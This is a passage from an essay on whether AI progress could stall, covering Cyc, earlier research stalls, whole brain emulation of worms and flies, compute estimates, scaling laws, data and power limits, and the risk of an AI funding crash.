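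Lenat (1995) gives examples of the rules: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. His staff looked for missing rules by studying what writers leave unsaid. If someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, readers know without thinking that the head is the horse's, just as they know that "its roof" would be the barn's. Cyc needed a rule saying that barns have no heads to work this out.

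Lenat expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading. By the time Lenat and Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* in 2023, Cyc had used all the labour in his original estimate. It had tens of millions of rules, though he had expected to need only a few hundred thousand, and it still hadn't begun to teach itself. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, puts the cost at $200 million.

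Slow reasoning may have held Cyc back more than a lack of knowledge. Its logical language could express almost anything a person might say, which made reasoning in it extremely slow. Lenat and Marcus report that the general reasoning program timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off. Cyc relied instead on specialised reasoners, each for one kind of problem, and their number grew from 20 in 1989 to over 1,100. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they used and often programmed those in.

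Language models achieved much of Cyc's goal by a different method. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on common sense. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By the end of 2019, a neural network had reached about 90% on a standard set of such sentences without being given hand-written rules about the world.

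Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models still lacked reliable reasoning and that Cyc could check their answers. Cyc's approach might return in that role, as part of a system built around a different method. Marcus admits in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that many people who know the project dismiss it as a failure. Cyc survived as a business, but mostly by doing ordinary expert-system work.

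### More computing power, or a new idea?

The dates below are approximate, because methods rarely stop or restart in a single year.

| Line of research | Stall began | What researchers thought was missing | What ended the stall | Wait | Did the stalled method return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1965 | A way to train hidden layers | Backpropagation, 1986 | 21 years | Yes, with smooth units |
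| Deep neural networks | 1995 | A way to train many layers | Large datasets and graphics chips, 2012 | 17 years | Yes |
| Machine translation | 1966 | Understanding of meaning | Statistics, 1990, then neural networks, 2016 | 24 years to the first results | No |
| Speech recognition | 2004 | Better statistical models and more recordings | Deep neural networks, 2011 | 7 years | Partly |
| Computer Go | mid-1990s | Human-like judgement of positions | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006, then AlphaGo, 2016 | 10 years to the first advance | No |
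| Cyc | Never took off | More everyday knowledge | Language models reached much of the goal | No recovery in 40 years | No |

One explanation for this record is that old ideas start to work once there is enough computing power and data. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but then leads to a plateau. The breakthrough comes later from search or learning, the two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

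Cyc, the early Go programs and AlexNet, whose design had existed since 1989, fit this pattern very well. Statistical translation also fits if Brown and colleagues were right about why Weaver's suggestion had produced no results.

Backpropagation and Monte Carlo tree search both owed more to new ideas than to faster computers. In 1965 nobody could reliably train even a very small network with two adjustable layers, and a faster computer would not have helped. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried judging Go moves by playing random games, but his program played very weakly. His computer was much slower than Coulom's, but he also lacked a search tree to direct the random games toward the most promising moves.

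The other restarts needed both more computing power and a way to use it. Speech researchers had tried small neural networks since the late 1980s, and in 2011 they had the chips to train large ones. AlphaGo combined a search method from 2006 with the kind of network that had won in 2012. Even Sutton writes that old approaches to speech lost out once computing power was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use", and nobody can schedule that kind of discovery.

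It is also largely unclear which problems Sutton's pattern covers. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the pattern held in the past but asks how wide a range of problems is suited to search and learning. We can't tell from a list of past successes, because it includes only problems where search and learning worked.

The last column of the table is encouraging if the goal matters and the method doesn't. Translation, Go and everyday common sense all advanced after researchers gave up on the approach that had stalled. But the cases are less independent than they look, because deep neural networks had a part in the recovery of speech, vision, Go and translation, all between 2011 and 2016. Those four recoveries largely reflect a single breakthrough, and if it had come ten years later, all four might have been delayed too.

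During a stall, small experiments give some hint of its cause. The failure of tiny networks in 1965 suggested that an idea was missing. In 1995 networks could read digits but not label photographs, which was consistent with a shortage of data and computing power. But these hints aren't reliable. Small collections of expert rules had also worked well in the early 1980s, and Lenat reasonably took that as a sign that a much larger collection would work better.

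## What holds up the attempt to copy the brain directly?

The programs that revived translation, speech recognition and Go matched human abilities without copying the brain. Whole brain emulation, the route Chalmers uses in the first of his existence arguments, would copy a particular brain in software. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

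*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the standard plan. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice under a microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons) and estimates how each part behaves. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, connected to a real or simulated body.

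Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying the brain directly requires no theory of the whole brain. Engineers would need to know how each part responds to its inputs, but not why a piece of cortex is wired the way it is. If they are right, emulation would largely avoid the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described.

The plan assumes that some level of detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Most experts at their 2007 workshop expected to need a level between 4, which tracks the brief electrical pulses (spikes) that neurons send, and 6, which adds the chemistry inside each cell. If events at the scale of molecules kept changing what the whole brain does, no simulation at a coarser level could be an emulation.

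Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress on the plan. It treats recording a living brain as a separate task, because dead tissue shows where the connections are but not how the neurons behave. It also requires an emulation to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

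### Forty years with the worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published a map of its neural wiring in 1986, after a 15-year project. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the work, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. The map combined parts of five animals. Researchers now have about ten wiring maps from individual worms, and up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

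Volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm in 2011 to build a complete digital worm. Their model can crawl, but when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback. The model could not yet follow a smell or learn.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added the feedback. Its 136 simulated neurons drive 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it, as real worms do. But Zhao and colleagues could check their cell models against electrical recordings from only five neurons. They estimated the other neurons' properties from their roles, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, presents a model that reproduces activity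 in a core group of neurons controlling forward and backward movement. Real worms also search for food, sleep, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. No model yet reproduces this whole range of behaviour with all 300 neurons.

Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best ones made good predictions for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated from the rate at which more data reduced the errors that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

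The forty-year wait for an emulation of such a small worm would be stronger evidence of a deep obstacle if thousands of people had tried, but few did, and the tools came late. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and no single laboratory has all the skills needed to emulate the worm.

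### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. It doesn't directly record how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes, or how readily each neuron fires. It can also leave unclear whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Judging by its genes, a worm neuron called AFD should inhibit its neighbour AIY, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that can drift to neurons with no wired connection to the sender.

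Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the signals. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time and watched the others using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. With 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 6% of these pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

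They then compared the responses with those of a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with strong simulated responses tended to respond more. But across all pairs, the R² was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have given a smaller error. Agreement remained poor even when Randi and colleagues chose the strength and sign of each wired connection to fit their measurements.

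To find out how much of the mismatch came from chemicals released outside the synapses, the researchers repeated the experiment with mutant worms that can't release most of these chemicals normally. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, but still poorly. The chemicals therefore explain some of the mismatch, but probably not all of it. Some of the error may also come from the simulation's simple assumptions about how neurons respond over time.

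Biologists have since started to map these signals too. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of which worm neurons can signal to which others through neuropeptides. As of the 2025 review, no worm simulation included these signals.

### Fruit flies

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole brain researchers have mapped at the level of synapses. The map in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software did the first tracing, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting it, according to the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Later maps add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced one of these, a map of a male fly with 166,700 neurons, in *5 amazing visuals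 show how the male fruit fly's brain map*.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly connectome into a very simple simulation. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks away over time. If neuron A has n synapses onto neuron B, each spike in A raises or lowers B's voltage by n × w. When B's voltage reaches a threshold, B fires and resets. Shiu and colleagues used the same w for every synapse and took all other values from earlier research, so w was the only number they could adjust.

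Shiu and colleagues then asked which types of neuron make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and tested 106 types in real flies. The model picked out 11 types, of which ten were correct, and missed four others. It therefore classified 101 of the 106 types correctly, or 95%, but guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%. Finding ten of the 14 types that work, with one false alarm, is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation that used the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations when the connection strengths were shuffled.

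One of the model's errors involves a type of neuron called Usnea, which seems to need neuropeptides the model leaves out. Another probably arises because neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used the same neuron model, without retuning it, to simulate 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and put the network in a simulated body. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and another turned the network's output into steps. The simulated flies walked around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached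 only 18%. Both versions used the same rules, so the difference must have come from the wiring.

This is the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram captures much of what a small brain does, but it also shows what the diagram leaves out. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and seven passed in full. The neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's neuron until the team added a gap junction by hand, because the connectome records only chemical synapses. A smell activated 68% of the cells in part of the fly's memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the smell was gone. To fix this, the team had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

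Realistic behaviour alone is poor evidence of a faithful copy. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a worm connectome that controls the body of a fly. An artificial network, trained by reinforcement learning, translates the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walks like a real fly but is biologically meaningless, since worms have no legs. Hobbyists have also connected the male fly's connectome to video games such as Minecraft and Doom. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and says most don't show the connectome turning what the fly senses into movement.

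### From flies to people

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded activity from many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive, which researchers have rarely managed in any animal. The mapped tissue is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of its neurons.

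| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | Complete | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 in the brain | Images complete, corrections under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the brain | Complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain | about one million |
| Human | about 86 billion | about a millionth of the brain | small samples, in hospital patients |

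At the rate people corrected the fly map, correcting a map of a mouse brain would take about 17,000 person-years, and a human brain about 20 million. Better software is quickly reducing this work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 in today's money in the original worm project, and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

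*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short companion to the review, projects that the cost of a connectome will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human connectome below $100 billion. The cost would have to halve every nine months to get there, but between 1986 and 2025 it halved about every five years on average. The decline may have been faster recently, but at the average rate the hundredfold fall needed to reach $1 would take about 35 years.

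Recording may be a harder problem than mapping. Researchers can slice and image a dead brain for as long as they like, but they have to record a living one while it is active, through tissue and without damaging it. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and most large recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of single neurons in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose finding the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying those rules to mammals. Nobody has found such rules yet, so emulating a human brain depends on finding them as well as on collecting more data.

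According to a summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithfully copying a brain of fewer than a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that an emulation of the human brain is "likely a few decades away".

### The Human Brain Project

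The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. His larger Human Brain Project won European Union backing in 2013, with an expected budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and management, and threatened to boycott the project. After a review, the organisers changed the leadership and put more of the money into shared research tools. In 2015 Markram's Blue Brain team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The team had measured few of the connections directly and used statistical rules to fill in most of them.

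The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers designed to run networks of spiking neurons, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing for epilepsy surgery. But it had not come close to simulating a working human brain. The project had put its money into simulating mammals while biologists still lacked the data to simulate a worm.

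### Is computing power the obstacle?

In 1997, the roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. He started with the retina, which detects edges and movement much as a computer vision program does, and reckoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the same job. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he multiplied to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

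Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy compared several ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. In one, he assumed that a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each spike. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After weighing all the methods, he thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These estimates assume the right software, which might be very hard to write. Copying the brain's internal workings could take far more computing power, as Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates show.

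| Estimate or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ |
| One Nvidia H100 chip (2022) | about 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: emulation with spiking neurons (level 4) | 10¹⁸ |
| El Capitan, a US government supercomputer | about 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100,000 H100 chips | about 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith: less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ |
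| Sandberg and Bostrom: emulation with detailed electrical activity in each cell (level 5) | 10²² |

Companies already run clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips, so computing speed is probably not what stops anyone from matching a brain. It is certainly not the obstacle to simulating a fly's brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's web page, describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons in the male fly's map that runs 1.46 times faster than real time on one consumer graphics card.

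For larger brains, memory is a bigger problem than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one chip can manage. But it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what a leading chip holds. If human neurons needed the same amount each, a model of a human brain would take between 4,500 and 9,000 such chips, which would have to exchange signals constantly. Several AI companies could afford that many chips, but they wouldn't have the data to build the model. If emulation needs level 5 detail, the machines of 2026 are also too slow.

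### Would missing biology hold back AI?

*Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog essay, argues that AI progress might stall before it matches the human brain. An introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms in the brain, and AI mostly imitates one of them, the connections between neurons. The essay emphasises dendrites, the branching structures that receive a neuron's inputs, and plasticity, the brain's ability to keep rewiring itself. If intelligence depends on such mechanisms, adding more artificial connections could eventually stop improving AI.

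Recent neuroscience strengthens this argument. In the worm, neuropeptides released by one neuron can change another's activity in under a second, so they are more than a slow background influence. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that reproducing the behaviour of one detailed model of a cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, largely because of what happens in the neuron's dendrites. Counting each synapse as one parameter therefore probably understates the brain's complexity. Hobbs and colleagues also listed continual learning, which the brain achieves through plasticity, among the abilities that are weak in current models.

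The usual reply is that AI can match the brain without copying its mechanisms, just as aircraft fly without feathers or flapping wings. A simulation that leaves out gap junctions fails to copy a fly's escape jump, but an engineer can make a robot jump some other way. The digital sphinx is a small example, because it walks like a fly with none of a fly's wiring. Some of the brain's mechanisms may exist only because cells are slow, have little energy and must build themselves. The dendrite experiment also supports this reply, since an ordinary artificial network reproduced the neuron's behaviour, although it needed many more units.

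The reply is convincing about copying, and current models already pass professional exams with almost none of the mechanisms in the textbook. But aircraft designers still learned from birds. The Wright brothers watched birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and built gliders whose wings could twist too. The brain may likewise contain a principle that AI still needs, and if researchers can find it only by studying brains, slow progress in neuroscience could delay AI. Even then, they would only need to understand that principle well enough to imitate it, which is a much smaller task than tracing 86 billion neurons.

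## Could data, computing power or money run out first?

Developers of language models need text, chips, electricity and money. Each further improvement takes far more of these than the last, so a shortage could slow AI progress even if no new ideas were needed.

### Diminishing returns

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how pretraining loss falls as developers use more compute. They worked with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) With compute divided well between model size and data, the loss L followed

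L = (K/C)^0.05

where C is the compute and K is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

This formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. Later researchers built this into the equation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as

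L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the reducible loss is everything above it. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the 0.05 exponent describes the total loss, while the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.15.

| | Total loss, no floor (2020) | Reducible loss only |
|---|---|---|
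| Exponent | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Effect of ten times the compute | 11% lower | 29% lower |
| Compute needed to halve it | about 1,000,000 times | about 100 times |

The second column shows much more improvement, but only in the reducible part of the loss. If that part is a third of the total, the two exponents predict almost the same small improvement in total loss, since a third of 0.15 is 0.05. As models approach the floor, the reducible part shrinks and the newer equation predicts less improvement than the older one.

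In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected another part of the 2020 work. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on bigger models. For ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow roughly equally. One of their fitted equations was

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

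where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the equation gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the data, used similar compute and comes out at 1.94. It also did better on most tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) works out how much compute the new division saves, and the saving grows with the size of the training run.

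*Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites studies finding that most other improvements don't change the exponent. A technique that makes training three times as efficient therefore has the same effect as tripling compute once. After that, cutting the reducible loss by another 29% still takes ten times the compute.

A steady improvement in loss requires exponential growth in inputs. Hobbs and colleagues reported that compute was growing fourfold a year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A small cut in loss can still greatly improve what a model can do, especially on long tasks where one mistake ruins the result. But if compute and data stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too.

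### Text

Hoffmann's equation also shows how a shortage of text would limit models. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.16, so even an infinitely large model could not get the loss below 1.85. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that increasing either parameters or data far beyond the other brings no benefit.

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expecting training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The revised dates are still plausible. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and a dataset of that size growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Hobbs and colleagues found, would reach 300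 trillion in a little over two years.

Training can continue after the stock of text is used up, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Further repeats help less and less, and researchers call the resulting plateau the data wall.

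Models can also write new training text, but *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains that this risks model collapse. When each model learns from the unchecked output of the previous one, rare facts and unusual phrasing gradually disappear.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried a safer method. They had a model rewrite real web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers, then trained new models on a mixture of originals and rewrites. In one experiment they used only five billion tokens of real text. A model with three billion parameters got worse after three passes through the originals. Rewrites helped at every model size they tried, even though the rewriting model was no larger than the new one and had learned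 from the same five billion tokens. The rewrites added no outside information, so the new models must have been getting more out of the same text.

In a second experiment, real text was plentiful and an outside model supplied the rewrites. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. The largest model predicted text better than the rewriting model on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute. So a model can surpass the one that wrote part of its training data. The big gains in mathematics and code are less impressive, because the rewriting model had been trained on better examples of both and its rewrites could carry over some of that knowledge.

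The largest of these experiments used 10²² operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The results make a sudden halt when data runs out seem less likely, but nobody has published a comparable test at the size of today's leading models.

Better selection of real text has probably mattered even more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs with public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is a doubling every 13 months.

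The 2019 dataset held only about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 researchers were collecting pages from the whole web and training a separate program to recognise the ones that improve a model. There is only so much to gain from filtering a fixed collection. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. If it adds little, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they see no particular reason to expect this.

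Their 12-to-3.7 ratio may not apply to large models, because a small model has limited capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han also think the comparison undervalues work on model design, which has mainly made it possible to do very large training runs without breakdowns. They add that the speed of AI progress doesn't depend on pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than new web pages, and in mathematics and programming a computer can produce such problems in bulk.

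### Chips and electricity

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to become the tightest physical limit, followed by chip supply and then data. Their ranking counts images, video and synthetic text as possible data, so data would rank higher if these were poor substitutes for human writing.

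Chip production is still growing quickly. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Demand for AI chips overall still exceeded supply. Chips have also become better suited to running AI agents, a task that depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

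The supply is also fragile because a single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could stop most new supply within months, and building equivalent factories elsewhere would take years.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. AI chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the largest training run uses four times as much compute each year, it needs nearly three times as much power, unless runs also get longer. At that rate, if the largest run draws one gigawatt today, the largest in three years would draw 23, about a twentieth of average US electricity consumption. Developers can spread a run over several sites and install their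 own gas turbines, but the power used for training almost certainly can't keep growing this fast for long.

*But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a person runs on about 100 watts and learns from far less text than a language model, so human intelligence is possible with very little power and text. The argument is sound, but like Chalmers's existence argument, it rules out only a permanent ceiling. The supplement predicts that a data shortage would delay AI only until someone invents a more data-efficient method, but nobody knows how long that would take.

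A shortage of power stations is different because engineers know how to build them, so a company can estimate how long the wait will be.

### The AI100 panel's judgement

The 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reported in November that scaling, which it credits with the chief advances of the past five years, is "running into data and compute constraints". The panel found that this shifts attention towards reasoning and the compute that models use to answer questions. AI100, based at Stanford, appoints a panel of experts every five years to assess the field, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford led this one. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's 12 main conclusions, of which this is the first.

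Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that new high-quality data is running short and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. The study's panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

That is a prediction that one method will stall while others advance. The last of the panel's 12 conclusions is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. Panels have also misjudged scaling before. In a talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge revisited the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

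Greater efficiency could help make up for a shortage. According to a 2024 estimate quoted in the online supplement, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8 each year. The table combines this rate with three assumptions about hardware, using the exponent of 0.15.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in compute, counting efficiency | Yearly fall in reducible loss |
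|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 11-fold | 30% |
| Electricity stays fixed, chips become 40% more efficient | 4-fold | 19% |
| Compute stays fixed | 2.8-fold | 14% |

On these figures, freezing compute would cut the rate of improvement by about half, which would be a serious slowdown but well short of a halt.

The last two rows are probably too optimistic. Researchers made those efficiency gains while compute was growing, and they needed that compute to test new methods. Some gains, such as the saving from Hoffmann's way of dividing compute, also grow with the size of the run. The doubling time in Patel and Han's small experiments was also longer, at 13 months rather than eight. With compute fixed, that would give a yearly fall of only about 9%.

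The panel's point about cost is well supported, though the companies have not yet cut back. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would rise from $40 billion a year to $640 billion after two years and about $2.6 trillion after three, which is more than any company has ever earned in annual revenue. Spending growth will therefore have to slow within a few years, whatever happens to the technology.

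### How the money could run out

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg's count (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on operations and construction than they took in. A profitable company can do this for a while, but only by using savings or borrowing.

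The AI laboratories depend more directly on investors. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost roughly $5 billion. The loss undercuts the online supplement, which cites the same revenue as a sign that ChatGPT is "printing money hand over fist". Both sales and costs have grown a great deal since 2024. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel's conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel found no effect of AI so far in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

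A collapse could begin with one laboratory. Laboratories contract years ahead to rent computing power and pay partly with investors' money. Cloud companies borrow and build because they expect that rent. If investors stopped funding a laboratory that was still losing money, it could not pay for the capacity it had reserved. The cloud company would still owe its own rent and interest, so lenders would charge it more and it would cancel orders for chips. Chip makers' shares would fall, and the next laboratory would find it harder to raise money. The fall would affect many other investors, because Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, according to the panel.

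Construction delays could put the same pressure on a company, because chips earn nothing until they are in a building with power, and they soon become outdated. In November, US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that 13 states would host 70% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states were electing governors, and nine candidates wanted to pause new data centres. Most ballot measures affect only one town or county, so a company can build elsewhere, but a pause across several of the 13 states would be much harder to avoid.

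### Would this be another AI winter?

The online supplement argues that the old pattern can't repeat, because public agencies paid for AI during the earlier winters and private companies with paying customers do so now. This argument has some merit. When DARPA or Britain's Science Research Council withdrew its funding, a laboratory might have had no other funder. A similar loss of funding today would require several large companies and many investors to withdraw, and customers who find a model useful would keep paying for it.

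But private investment in expert systems didn't prevent the second winter, and investors tend to leave together. Far more money is also at stake now. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost about $1 billion over ten years, while Anthropic now spends almost ten times that total in a quarter, before adjusting for inflation.

Much of what the money has paid for would survive a crash. Trained models would still run, and anyone can already copy the many capable ones whose weights are public. Published methods would remain, as would the people who know how to use them. Buyers could get data centres and chips cheaply, as they did with unused optical fibre after the telecoms crash of 2001. But chips wear out or become outdated within several years, so they would not stay useful for as long as the fibre did.

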